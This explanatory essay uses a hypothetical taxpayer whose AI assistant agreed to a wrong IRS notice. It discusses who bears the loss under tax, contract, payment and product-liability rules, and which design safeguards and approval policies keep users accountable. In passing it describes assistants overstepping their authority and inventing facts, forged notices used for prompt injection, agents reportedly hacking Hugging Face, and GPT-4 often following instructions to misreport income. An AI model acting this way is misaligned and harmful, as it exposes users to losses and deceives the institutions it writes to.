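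Maria has one argument that these taxpayers lacked. Their programs mostly did arithmetic on numbers they had typed in, whereas an assistant can receive the right statement and still invent a purchase price. The line about inputs doesn't cover that mistake. She could also claim that the assistant gave her the kind of legal advice that Boyle lets people rely on. However, the Tax Court normally requires a competent professional adviser, and an assistant whose provider tells users to check its work is unlikely to qualify. The Busch decision is a bigger problem for Maria, because she can't claim to have checked a reply carefully if she never opened it.

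Courts have also begun to see AI-written papers from people without lawyers. In a British case from 2023, Felicity Harber appealed against a penalty of about £3,265 for failing to tell HMRC about a capital gain. She cited nine earlier decisions that AI had invented. The tax tribunal accepted that she hadn't known they were false, but she lost her appeal because she had no excuse under the real law. In Sanders v. United States (2025), the US Court of Federal Claims warned an unrepresented claimant about citations that AI had apparently made up, but imposed no fine. Both courts were lenient about the invented cases, but neither had to decide whether to excuse a taxpayer for an invented fact on their tax form.

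UK law on late returns is a little more flexible than Boyle, because relying on another person can be a reasonable excuse if the taxpayer took reasonable care to avoid the failure. HMRC's examples of reasonable excuses include a computer or software failure just before or during an online return, but not relying on someone else who didn't send it. An AI assistant's failure to file could fit either description. Either way, a user who never checked whether the return had gone in would struggle to show reasonable care.

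### Recovering the money from the provider

Maria's best chance of getting her $2,775 back is to claim a refund from the IRS with her purchase records. A court would probably expect her to try that before suing anyone. If the claim succeeds, she loses just the cost and trouble of making it. She needs money from the provider only if she has missed the time limit or the IRS refuses.

Lee could sue his accountant for negligence. The position of an assistant's user is much less certain. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq about AI payments, no statute settles what happens when an assistant goes beyond its user's authority, so courts have to look at what the user said, how the assistant interpreted it and what records exist. In the article's example, an assistant books a connecting flight exactly as instructed but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user never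 mentioned needing a workable connection because she assumed she would get one.

The contract may settle the matter before a court reaches such details. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Separate consumer terms can leave a user with little compensation. OpenAI's 2024 terms for consumers outside Europe limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the past 12 months. Under a cap like that, a user paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, less than a tenth of Maria's loss.

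Consumers in the UK and EU have more protection against such terms. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business must perform a service with reasonable care and skill and can't exclude that duty. It can limit what it pays for a breach, but not to less than the price of the service, and a court can refuse to enforce an unfair limit. Under EU rules on digital services, customers can demand a fix, a lower price or an end to the contract if the service doesn't work as it should, but compensation is largely left to each country. One wrong letter doesn't by itself prove a lack of care, however. The provider could argue that it warned the user to check and that every assistant on the market makes mistakes.

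A negligence claim avoids some of the contract's terms, but many US states don't allow people to sue in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant owed them a special duty, as accountants and lawyers do to their clients. Maria would have to persuade a court that offering to handle someone's official mail creates a similar duty. That argument is reasonable, and it gets stronger if the provider advertises the assistant for tax notices. But the provider could reply that she had switched off the approval request, or had approved the form without reading it.

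Claims that AI is a defective product have had some success in the United States. Dickinson Wright cites Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which a federal court in Florida let such claims proceed in 2025. That case concerned the death of a teenager who had used a chatbot. A tax overpayment is neither an injury nor property damage, the harms that product liability law developed to address.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive has the same limit. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including cloud software. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless, and courts can presume some of this when the technology is very complex. But the damage must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption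 of data that the person didn't use for work. The directive's introductory text excludes purely financial loss. If Maria lived in Spain and her assistant agreed to too much tax, she couldn't claim the money under the directive.

Her position might be different if the assistant had destroyed her only copy of the brokerage statement. The new EU rules cover lost data and the financial losses that result from it, so she could try to argue that the extra tax was one of those losses. The date could also matter, because OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers in the EU a week before the new rules began to apply. The older directive would govern that version unless a later update changed it enough to make it a new product. The UK still has its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which doesn't cover purely financial loss either.

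In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to prove fault in legal claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A European user with a purely financial loss therefore has to rely on ordinary national law.

### What the Air Canada case settles

People often cite Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) to show that companies must answer for their AI. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It wrongly told him he could apply for the reduction after flying. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own words. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded him about C$650, plus interest and fees. The law firm Dickinson Wright expects US courts to agree.

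Applied to Maria's letter, the Air Canada case works against her because she is in the airline's position. Air Canada had to bear the cost when its chatbot told an outsider something false, and Maria's assistant told the IRS something false.

The decision would help her more if the assistant had told her that ticking the agreement box only confirmed she had received the notice, and she had then ticked it herself. Like Moffatt, she would have relied on a false statement from a company's own system. But a customer can reasonably believe what an airline tells him about its own fares, because the airline ought to know them. A provider has no such authority over tax law, and its terms probably warn against relying on the answer. The decision also came from a Canadian small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind courts anywhere else.

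### How banks and card companies divide the loss

Payment law has dealt for decades with people who give someone else their card or password. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. If a customer gives someone her login details to make payments, the bank can treat those payments as authorised, even if they go beyond what she wanted. According to the article on Mondaq, the same would probably apply if she gave the details to an AI. Once she tells the bank that she has withdrawn permission, it can no longer treat later payments as authorised.

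So if Maria's assistant pays the IRS $3,000 from her bank account, she probably can't make the bank return it. It is less clear whether she could recover a payment caused by prompt injection. US regulators treat a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster tricked the customer into revealing her login, but Maria willingly gave her login to the assistant, and the fraudster only influenced what the assistant did with it.

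The Blaze (2026) reports that under Wells Fargo's and Citi's terms, customers who let an AI agent use their accounts accept responsibility for its mistakes. For ordinary mistakes, this adds little to what Regulation E already implies. If a payment counts as unauthorised, the terms can't take away the customer's protection, because federal law doesn't let consumers waive it.

Credit cards leave more room for a dispute. Under Regulation Z, a charge is authorised if the person who made it had real or apparent authority, and this probably covers charges made by an assistant that overstepped. But a customer can also dispute a charge for goods or services that she didn't accept or that weren't delivered as agreed. According to Mondaq's article, the shop usually bears the loss if she wins, and customers may misuse this route when they simply dislike what the assistant bought. A customer can't dispute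 a tax payment on these grounds, because the IRS isn't selling goods or services.

Under UK and EU law, the first question is whether the customer consented to the payment in the way she had agreed with her bank. The bank normally has to refund a payment she didn't authorise, unless she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. If she gave an assistant her password against the bank's terms, the bank could well argue that she was grossly negligent.

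American Express goes further than the law requires. It told CBS News that it "will protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error" when they use specified agents. Kiplinger describes it as the only card company currently offering such protection. American Express can verify which agent is making a purchase and build the cost of mistakes into its fees. The offer shows that a company can insure users against an assistant's errors when transactions are standard and losses are easy to measure. It may not help Maria, though. She would have to pay her tax with the card through a covered agent, and American Express would have to treat a payment she had mistakenly agreed to as agent error.

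### A bill about hacking

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Under the bill, as Dickinson Wright describes it, companies that build or run AI agents could face civil and criminal liability when those agents hack into other people's systems. The bill responds to incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Existing computer-crime laws generally require proof that someone intended the break-in or knew about it, which is hard to show when a company didn't know what its agents were doing.

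If Congress passes it, the bill could matter to someone whose gym reservation disappears because a stranger's assistant exploited a flaw in the booking system. It would do nothing about Maria's form, because her assistant didn't exploit a flaw. It signed in with her own login, used the upload page as the IRS intended and ticked the wrong box.

### Who bears Maria's $2,775?

The table assumes that the assistant agreed to the notice without Maria's review and that she has paid the $3,000. For rules from outside the United States, it also assumes that she lives where they apply.

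| Rule | Who bears the $2,775? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Maria | The signed form counts as hers unless she proves otherwise |
| Error rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Maria | It covers a person's slip with someone else's software |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | Maria | It covers only contracts, and the IRS had no reason to suspect a mistake |
| Boyle, Lee and the software cases | Maria | They concern penalties and don't reduce the tax |
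| Refund claim | The IRS returns it, if she claims in time | She never owed the money |
| Provider's terms | Mostly Maria | A cap like OpenAI's in 2024 would leave her at least $2,535 short |
| Negligence | Maria, unless a court finds that the provider owed her a special duty | The loss is purely financial |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Maria | It leaves out purely financial loss |
| Moffatt | Maria, or possibly the provider if its assistant misled her into agreeing | She is the one who put the assistant to work |
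| Regulation E and the banks' terms | Maria | She gave the assistant her login |
| American Express's protection | Possibly American Express | Only if the agent and the tax payment both qualify |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, if passed | Maria | The assistant didn't hack anything |

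## Which design choices keep the user accountable?

Maria usually has to answer for what her assistant sends, so its design should let her control a reply before it goes out and explain or correct it afterwards. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that when a user stops checking each step, the checking has to happen elsewhere, mostly in the software around the model, which sets the assistant's permissions, records what it does and determines when it must stop. They call this the "reduced-supervision paradox". An assistant is more useful the less its user has to watch it, but she then depends more on that software.

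### One reply in seven stages

Shi and DiFranzo, at Lehigh University, test a system by following one action through seven stages, which they call an action path. The table shows these stages for the reply in which Maria accepts the share sale but disputes the size of her gain.

| Stage | Question | Maria's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what, and until when? | Maria allows the assistant to answer this notice by day 30 |
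| Action | Which step changes something outside the assistant? | The final upload to the IRS |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to the result? | The notice, the brokerage statement, the form as sent and the IRS's confirmation |
| Checkpoint | Where can someone still stop it? | Just before the final upload |
| Validation | Who checks it, and against what? | Maria, or a separate program, compares the purchase price with the statement |
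| Recovery | What can someone repair? | Maria can send a correction but can't take back what she disclosed |
| Contestation | Who can challenge the action, and who reviews the challenge? | Maria can complain to the provider, and so should a spouse who filed jointly with her |

These stages protect Maria only if they all apply to the same action. An assistant might ask before it sends an email but not before it uploads a form. It might record the upload but not which permission covered it. If Maria approves a plan on day 2 and the assistant finds the brokerage statement on day 5, she had no evidence to check when she approved the plan.

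Being able to contest an action is especially important for people who never used the assistant, such as the stranger whose gym reservation disappeared, because they have no log to check. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action an identifier, so that an affected person can ask the provider about it without seeing the user's whole conversation.

They examined 63 public documents about AI agents to find out how much of this path the public can follow. The documents included 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

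| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation (how the agent uses tools) | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoint placement | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 34 |

A general promise of human oversight counted as partial rather than "clearly visible" unless the document made clear when the review took place and which actions it covered. Asking a model to check its own work didn't automatically count as independent validation, and retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery. Only one document clearly described a way to challenge a decision, and it was about AI in general, not agents.

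Much of the gap depends on this standard. If partial cases count too, 46 documents cover checkpoints and 40 cover recovery, compared with 55 for tools and 60 for traces. Most documents therefore mention these safeguards but leave out details that Maria would need, such as whether the assistant stops before or after the upload. One person did the main coding, and Shi and DiFranzo do not report that a second coder checked where the line between "partial" and "clear" fell.

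They also chose documents that described agents in detail, so the sample isn't representative. Researchers writing about a coding agent have little reason to describe a complaints procedure. The pattern was similar in the other documents, but there were only 17. Most importantly, the audit covers only what providers and researchers have published, so it may miss good safeguards that nobody has described and include some that don't work.

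### What each safeguard can and can't do

A narrow permission limits the harm from later mistakes. Maria could let the assistant contact only the IRS, only about this notice and only until day 30. Some payment systems already work this way. CX Network's *ChatGPT's "Instant Checkout" lets shoppers buy inside chat* describes a feature that paid with a token tied to one shop and one amount, so a stolen token would have been of little use elsewhere.

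Software can easily enforce limits on the recipient, amount or date. An instruction like "don't admit that I owe the tax" is much harder to enforce because the software has to interpret the letter. A permission can also expire too early. If it ends on day 30 and the IRS grants more time, the assistant will stop work before the new deadline unless Maria renews the permission.

In draft-only mode the assistant can't send anything. This protects Maria from a bad letter, but she can still miss the 30-day deadline if she leaves a good one in her drafts folder. The restriction also has to cover every way the assistant could submit something. An assistant that can't send email but can use her browser could still submit the form on the IRS website.

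A preview that sets each fact beside its source is more reliable if software copies the relevant line from Maria's brokerage statement, because the model might misquote it. But a preview can't show a document that the assistant never found. If Maria bought some of the shares through a second broker at a different price, the reply would be wrong even if every number matched its source.

A delay before sending gives Maria another chance to cancel after she approves a reply. Some email programs let users cancel a message for a few seconds, which is long enough to notice a missing attachment but not to find a ten-year-old statement. When an official reply isn't due for weeks, a day would be more useful. The assistant has to hold the reply during the delay, because Maria can't recall an upload once the IRS has it. Many systems have no delay. Cubeo AI, a platform for AI agents, warns that users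 can't undo an approval because the tool runs immediately.

Delays and approval requests have opposite effects when a user doesn't respond. If Maria ignores an approval request, the assistant sends nothing (on Cubeo AI's platform, the request stays pending), but if she ignores a delayed message, it goes out. A delay therefore suits a message asking for more time, where the main danger is doing nothing, while approval is better for a statement about her shares.

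The assistant also needs to check who sent the notice, using something other than the notice. Software can verify an email's digital signature, which shows the domain it came from, or look for the same notice in Maria's IRS account. A scanned paper letter has no email signature to verify. The check should be separate from the model that read the letter, since a forgery that got past the model once may do so again. Even a perfect check only shows that the IRS sent the notice, so it would pass Maria's real CP2000 even though the proposed tax is wrong.

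An action record helps Maria explain the reply later. Shi and DiFranzo want such a record to connect the original request with the permission, the data used, the tool call and the checks. Ordinary software should write the record as the events happen, because the model's own report may be wrong. The provider also needs to keep the record long enough, because one deleted after 30 days won't help with a refund claim two years later.

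A complete log creates a privacy risk because it would include Maria's financial documents and perhaps other people's messages. Shi and DiFranzo also warn that providers may offer more logging as a substitute for accountability. A complete log could show Maria exactly how her assistant agreed to $3,000 in tax without helping her recover any of it.

Finally, the reply could carry a label showing the IRS that an assistant wrote it. An examiner might then ask for the source of an odd figure, and institutions could count AI-written letters more accurately. But the IRS couldn't learn from "written by AI" whether Maria has read the letter. A more useful label would distinguish a letter she reviewed from one the assistant sent under a standing permission.

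The label wouldn't transfer responsibility, and the IRS couldn't easily tell whether it was true. If institutions answered labelled letters more slowly, users would have a reason to remove the label, and those who honestly kept it would wait longest. OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address. If a dot could answer institutions from that address, the institutions would at least see that the reply hadn't come from the user's usual account.

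### Signed proof of permission

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes three digital credentials that institutions could verify. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third states what the user has authorised the agent to do and until when. The design builds on standards that websites already use to let people sign in with an account from another company.

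The third credential carries a digital signature, which Maria's device creates with a private key that only she controls. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that her key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since.

Suppose Maria signs a credential that lets her assistant ask the IRS for more time on this notice until 31 March. The IRS would check the signature, the date and whether she had withdrawn permission. If the assistant then ticked the agreement box, the IRS could refuse the form because the credential didn't cover that step. A password can't set limits like this. Under the proposal, as Shi and DiFranzo describe it, a broad request doesn't automatically authorise every later step.

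Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, address the risk that someone could replace the model inside an agent without changing its credential. The agent Maria authorised might then not be the one that writes to the IRS. They would also record a fingerprint of the model and monitor whether the agent's behaviour still matches it. Their system is meant for open markets where no central authority registers agents. A tax office could keep its own register, so it might not need all of these measures.

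A valid credential doesn't show that the letter is accurate, and Maria's signature doesn't make a vague permission such as "deal with my post" any clearer. South and colleagues suggest translating plain-language permissions into rules that software can enforce. The translation can contain mistakes, so Maria should see the rules before she signs.

The IRS would also have to accept these credentials and probably change its rules on who may act for a taxpayer. A provider can enforce the same limits itself without waiting for the IRS, but then Maria has to trust the provider.

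### What current assistants ask users to approve

OpenAI's dots ask the user before making purchases, filling in saved logins and taking "important actions", a term OpenAI doesn't define. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot prepares a refund request for a television and starts it once the user agrees.

Purchases have the clearest protection. OpenAI's payment wallet hides the card details from both the dot and the shop, so a dot can't copy the card number into another website, even under a prompt injection attack. But the approval step for purchases wouldn't cover ticking the agreement box on a CP2000, which commits Maria to $3,000 without an immediate payment.

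Users can tap a dot's profile to see its work in progress and what it is monitoring in the background. They can also review recent results and delete tasks. This mainly gives users a record of what the dot does, with some power to stop unfinished work, but deleting a task won't retract a letter the dot has already sent.

For apps connected to ChatGPT more generally, OpenAI offers up to four permission settings:

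- ask before reading information or making changes
- read freely but ask before changes
- allow low-risk actions
- allow all supported actions

A user can choose different settings for two accounts on the same app, so Maria could be stricter with the mailbox that receives official letters. The help page lists sending an email, deleting a record and sharing financial information as examples of actions that may need more review, but it doesn't mention dots. ChatGPT may deny a sensitive action without asking the user. Changing a permission setting doesn't disconnect the account, which requires a separate step.

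Han AI, a much smaller assistant that people use through Telegram, is more explicit about which actions need approval. According to Han AI's *Approvals*, the assistant by default waits for approval before it sends email, spends money, contacts a third party or makes a material change to the user's stored profile. It can read, search, summarise and create documents without asking.

This list has two advantages for Maria. Any message to the IRS would presumably count as contacting a third party, so she would have to approve it even if the assistant classified it as routine. Requiring her approval for profile changes could also stop an early mistake from spreading, such as a guessed purchase price that the assistant would otherwise save and reuse in later letters. The disadvantage, as with Google's and Meta's rules, is that she would have to approve trivial messages too.

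*Approvals & safety*, from Protocol, another small company, bases its rule on how much harm a mistake could do. Protocol's agent acts immediately if an action is private and reversible, but waits for approval if the action would be visible to a client, move money or be impossible to undo. These criteria are close to the definition of a consequential action, but the software still has to identify which actions can't be undone.

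OpenAI was once stricter about email. It required users of o3 Operator, an earlier browser agent, to use a "Watch Mode" on high-risk websites such as email, and the agent refused the highest-risk tasks. Requiring users to watch a dot would defeat its purpose, which is to keep working when they aren't there.

### A threshold for acting alone

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a more graduated rule than these lists. It defines a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that an AI agent may take on its own. The agent must be sufficiently confident that an action is authorised, and more serious actions require more confidence.

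An authorised action has to pass four tests. The agent must be doing the right task, using acceptable evidence, following a permitted method and acting within its authority. In one example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may reserve a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, but it can't buy the ticket without approval. It must also use the current travel policy. If it uses an old one, it fails the evidence test, even if the flight it chooses turns out to be fine.

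In symbols, an agent may take action *a* without asking if:

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) | h, K] ≥ α(R(a))

The letters σ, ε, π and ι stand for the four tests in the order given above, and ∧ means "and". The left side is the estimated probability that the action passes all four, given what has happened so far (h) and the rules that apply (K). R(a) is the action's severity. As severity rises, the threshold α can rise but can't fall.

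Suppose Maria has given her assistant standing permission to ask for more time and told it to prepare a full reply. The thresholds and probabilities below are invented.

| Reply | Severity | Threshold | Estimated probability | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more time | Low | 0.90 | 0.96 | Sends the request |
| Ignore the notice | Medium | 0.95 | 0.10 | Asks Maria |
| Send purchase records | High | 0.98 | 0.89 | Asks Maria |
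| Dispute the whole change | High | 0.98 | 0.30 | Asks Maria |
| Agree | Very high | 0.999 | 0 | Can't agree until she has read the form |

The request for more time gets 0.96 because the assistant estimates a 0.99 chance of passing each of the four tests, and the product of those chances is about 0.96. For the purchase records, the chances are 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.95, which multiply to about 0.89. Both calculations assume that the tests are independent. Agreeing gets zero because it fails the authority test, since Maria can't truthfully declare that she understands the consequences of a form she hasn't seen.

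An assistant can ignore the notice without using a tool, so a check that runs only before outgoing messages would miss it. For the rule to cover this case, the software would need to treat closing a notice without a reply as an action.

Actions that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Maria might let the assistant add bills to a payment list and pay whatever is on it. If it adds the CP2000 by mistake, it could pay $3,000 without exceeding either permission. Armesto and Kolb therefore also require a test of the whole sequence of actions. In their terms, adding a condition to a permission can only shrink the envelope, but giving the assistant a new tool can enlarge it.

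The hardest part is estimating the probability that an action is authorised. If an assistant gives many actions a probability of 0.96, about 96% of them should turn out to be authorised. Checking this for rare and serious actions takes a lot of data. Even if a provider examined 3,000 similar replies and found none that were unauthorised, it could only just conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of unauthorised replies was below one in 1,000. Other users' notices and wishes will also differ from Maria's.

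The four tests also aren't really independent. If the assistant mistakes the notice for a bill, it may wrongly conclude that paying is the right task, that the notice is good evidence and that a permission to pay bills applies. It could then be very confident in a bad action. Someone who forges a notice will also try to raise that confidence. Sometimes the assistant has no right answer to estimate, because Maria hasn't decided what she wants.

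Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that such estimates can be badly calibrated or gamed. A provider that wants fewer interruptions could lower the thresholds. Armesto and Kolb report no experiment, and both are executives at a company that develops related software. For Maria's extension request, a fixed rule may work better than a probability. Software can check the notice number, date and recipient, confirm that the message matches the one she wrote, and stop if anything differs.

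### Rules, goals and honesty

The delegation envelope checks whether Maria authorised an action, so it wouldn't necessarily stop a false statement that she wanted the assistant to make. People may also be more willing to let a machine lie for them if they don't have to spell out the lie. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

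In the main task, people saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number, so they had a reason to lie. Some made the report themselves, while others had a machine do it. Those using the machine gave it exact rules for what to report after each roll, chose the examples it would learn from, or set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the result themselves. The share fell to about 75% when they wrote exact rules for the machine, and to between 12% and 16% when they used the dial. To cheat with exact rules, people had to write an instruction such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", while with the dial they only had to ask for more profit. The effect appeared both when people had to use a machine and when they could choose whether to use one.

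The researchers also used a task much closer to Maria's situation. Participants earned money and then reported their income for tax, so they could keep more by reporting less. They gave instructions in ordinary language, and either another person or a language model carried them out. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, human agents complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 complied 61%. In the die task, the figures were 42% and 93%.

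Adding a prohibition to the model's instructions reduced cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. A specific ban, such as one on misreporting income, worked better than a general reminder to behave ethically.

These results don't show that most users would lie to the IRS, because the sums were small, there was no risk of prosecution, and a dial marked "profit" may have made cheating look like an acceptable part of the game. The results are also weaker for written instructions than for the dial, since people didn't consistently request more cheating from machines than from other people. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may refuse more often.

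Still, "get this tax bill as low as you can" is much like the profit setting on the dial. It gives the assistant a goal and lets it choose the method. If the assistant then claims that Maria paid $20,500 for her shares, she benefits from a false statement that she never explicitly requested and may not know about.

Permissions should therefore state the result Maria wants, what the assistant may do, and which facts it may use. For the full reply, she could write: "Prepare a response to this CP2000. Take the purchase price only from my brokerage statement. If you can't find it, leave the price blank and tell me. Don't send anything until I have read it." For the extension, she could write: "From 22 to 31 March, you may send the IRS the message below, once. Don't add anything about my shares or what I owe. If they ask a question, stop and tell me."

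Few people will write instructions this detailed for every letter. A provider could offer instruction templates for common notices, with the restrictions already filled in, so users would only need to check the dates and sources. A user could still change a template to claim a purchase price of $20,500, but she would have to enter the false figure herself.

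## Which actions should assistants be permitted to take without review?

A provider can make an assistant stop for review before any action, but someone has to decide which actions should require it. Some people think a person should approve every consequential action. Others think that permission should depend on what is at stake, that competent adults should decide for themselves, or that the institution receiving the assistant's message should decide.

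"Permitted" can also mean that an action is lawful, that the provider's settings allow it, or that the institution accepts it, and none of these guarantees the others. If Maria lived in Germany, she could lawfully email an objection to a benefits office, and her assistant's settings might let it send one, but the office wouldn't treat it as valid. If her assistant ticks the agreement box on the CP2000, the settings may allow it and the IRS may process the form, even though its statement that she understands the consequences is false.

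A setting may also do less than its label suggests. On 27 November 2026, two Californians sued Perplexity, claiming that its Comet browser kept sending the company the full address of each page they visited after they switched off access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* notes that the court hasn't ruled on the claims.

### Approval for every consequential action

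Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, provide a starting point for the strictest view. The argument runs as follows:

1. The more control a user gives up to an AI agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. Mistakes build up over several steps, and steps that look safe separately can combine to cause harm.
3. High-stakes decisions need human judgement, because a person can see that something is wrong and say no.
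4. People can use that judgement only if they check each consequential action before it takes effect.

Therefore, a person should approve every consequential action.

Mitchell and her co-authors, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, defend the first three premises but not the fourth. They object to "fully autonomous" agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, and prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

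Their limit on autonomy is different from a rule requiring approval. On their five-level scale, an assistant that decides which of its developer's tools to use, and when, is one level below full autonomy. Such an assistant could agree to $3,000 in tax without asking Maria and still not be a system they want to prohibit. An assistant that writes and runs its own programs could count as fully autonomous even if it asked her before sending every message.

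To support the first premise, Mitchell and colleagues judged how greater autonomy in agents would affect 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that more autonomous agents pose greater risks to privacy, safety and security, although they can also be more helpful and efficient. They based this on earlier research, industry surveys and product descriptions, and didn't measure how often agents cause harm. They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

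The main objection is that people often approve actions without much judgement. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment allowed a dangerous command, and Maria could approve a bad letter just as easily. A defender of review could reply that the missile warning shows how to review properly, because the people checking it had other evidence to compare it with. Official notices are also rare enough that a provider could reasonably make users slow down and read them. This is a good reply, but it supports a much more demanding review than clicking a button marked "approve".

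### Permission that depends on the stakes

The second position rests on three premises. The first is that review takes time and misses some mistakes, so people should save it for actions where the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort. The second is that an unreviewed action is more dangerous if it could cause a large loss, is hard to undo or affects other people. The third is that someone can judge these factors well enough beforehand. Armesto and Kolb defend a version of this view with their delegation envelope, which requires more confidence for more serious actions.

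The last premise is the weakest, because an assistant that misreads a letter will probably misjudge the stakes too. Defenders can partly avoid this problem by sorting actions in advance instead of asking the assistant to judge each letter. For example, a provider could require review for every message to a public body except those on a short list, such as requests for more time. Users would get some unnecessary review requests, but a reply based on a misread letter would be less likely to go out without review.

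Someone also has to decide which assistants to trust. Zhang and Xu propose certifying assistants that meet checkable standards for security, record-keeping, data use and the number of requests they make. Websites couldn't refuse a certified assistant just because it was software, but they could still block uncertified ones.

In Zhang and Xu's economic model, certification can work better than giving either websites or users complete control. Their simulations use illustrative numbers and don't estimate the effects on any real dispute. An assistant could also meet all these standards and still misread Maria's notice, which is the larger problem for her. Certification might help the IRS decide which assistants to let in, but someone would still have to decide which replies need review.

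### Delegation as a competent adult's choice

People already let accountants, solicitors and relatives deal with institutions for them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that they should usually be able to use software in a similar way:

1. The user is entitled to use a service herself.
2. An assistant acting for her exercises her entitlement and doesn't need one of its own.
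3. She may choose how to exercise it, just as she may choose which browser to use.

So a website needs a good reason to stop her from using an assistant.

According to the paper, the fact that many websites forbid customers to share an account with a friend doesn't undermine the second premise. The friend benefits from a service they might otherwise have paid for, while an assistant doesn't benefit and would never have been a customer.

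Zhang and Xu add an economic argument. Users spend time setting up an assistant, and developers spend money adapting it to particular websites. Both have less reason to do so if a website can block the assistant afterwards or demand a share of the gains. But Zhang and Xu don't support an unlimited right to automate. If users had complete control, the provider wouldn't have to pay for all the harm its assistant caused other people, so it would probably spend too little on safety.

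Both papers are mainly about access to accounts. Maria could have every right to use an assistant and still be expected to read the letters it writes. To support unreviewed action, this position also needs the premise that competent adults may accept the risk of actions they haven't checked. That premise is plausible when the risk falls on them, as it does when they leave their taxes to an accountant.

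But an accountant owes professional duties to her client, while it is unclear what an assistant's provider would owe Maria. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* addresses this by supporting only agents that stay within the user's instructions, prove their authority and operate under duties of loyalty to the user. Those conditions would answer much of the objection, but the law doesn't yet clearly impose such duties on providers.

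### A decision for the receiving institution

Amazon has defended the fourth position in its dispute with Perplexity. The first premise is that an institution owns its systems and bears much of the cost when automated visitors overload or misuse them. The second is that it can't reliably tell a customer's assistant from a malicious program if the assistant doesn't identify itself. The third is that US law generally doesn't require a business to help its rivals, as the Supreme Court held in a 2004 case about Verizon's telephone network. Amazon concludes that it should decide whether assistants may use its store.

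Some evidence supports the first premise. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, platforms say that an agent handling one request can create 20 times as much traffic as a person. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia pages, and volunteers banned it once they noticed. Hundreds of such agents might overwhelm the volunteers.

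However, most AI traffic doesn't come from assistants. The same paper cites an estimate that programs collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents at the peak in 2025. Blocking all automated visitors to stop these programs would also shut out the agents working for customers.

A tax office has another reason to set the rules. It has to know whether a reply is valid, and the law often specifies who may sign one. If the IRS accepted any form sent from Maria's account, it might treat her as having agreed to a tax bill she had never considered.

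The objection to this position is that an institution may use its power to protect itself at the public's expense. Amazon has its own AI agents, and Perplexity accuses it of trying to protect its advertising, which software doesn't look at. Zhang and Xu point out that a restriction can both improve security and keep out competitors. A customer who dislikes Amazon's rules can at least shop elsewhere, but Maria can't choose another tax authority.

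*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* suggests a compromise in which assistants identify themselves and websites disclose how they treat assistants. A website could still restrict assistants, but only to address a concrete risk, when no milder measure would work and the benefits justify the drawbacks. Under this test, the IRS could refuse a declaration that Maria hadn't read, but it would struggle to justify blocking an assistant that only downloaded her records at a normal speed. Amazon could reply that outsiders would then second-guess its security decisions, often with less information than it has.

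### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the assistant in its Comet browser, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. Amazon had repeatedly told Perplexity to keep the assistant out. Comet didn't send the identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

A 2016 case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, seemed to favour Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit let a website withdraw an outside company's access even though users had willingly given the company their passwords. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while its case with Amazon continued, but the Ninth Circuit put that order on hold.

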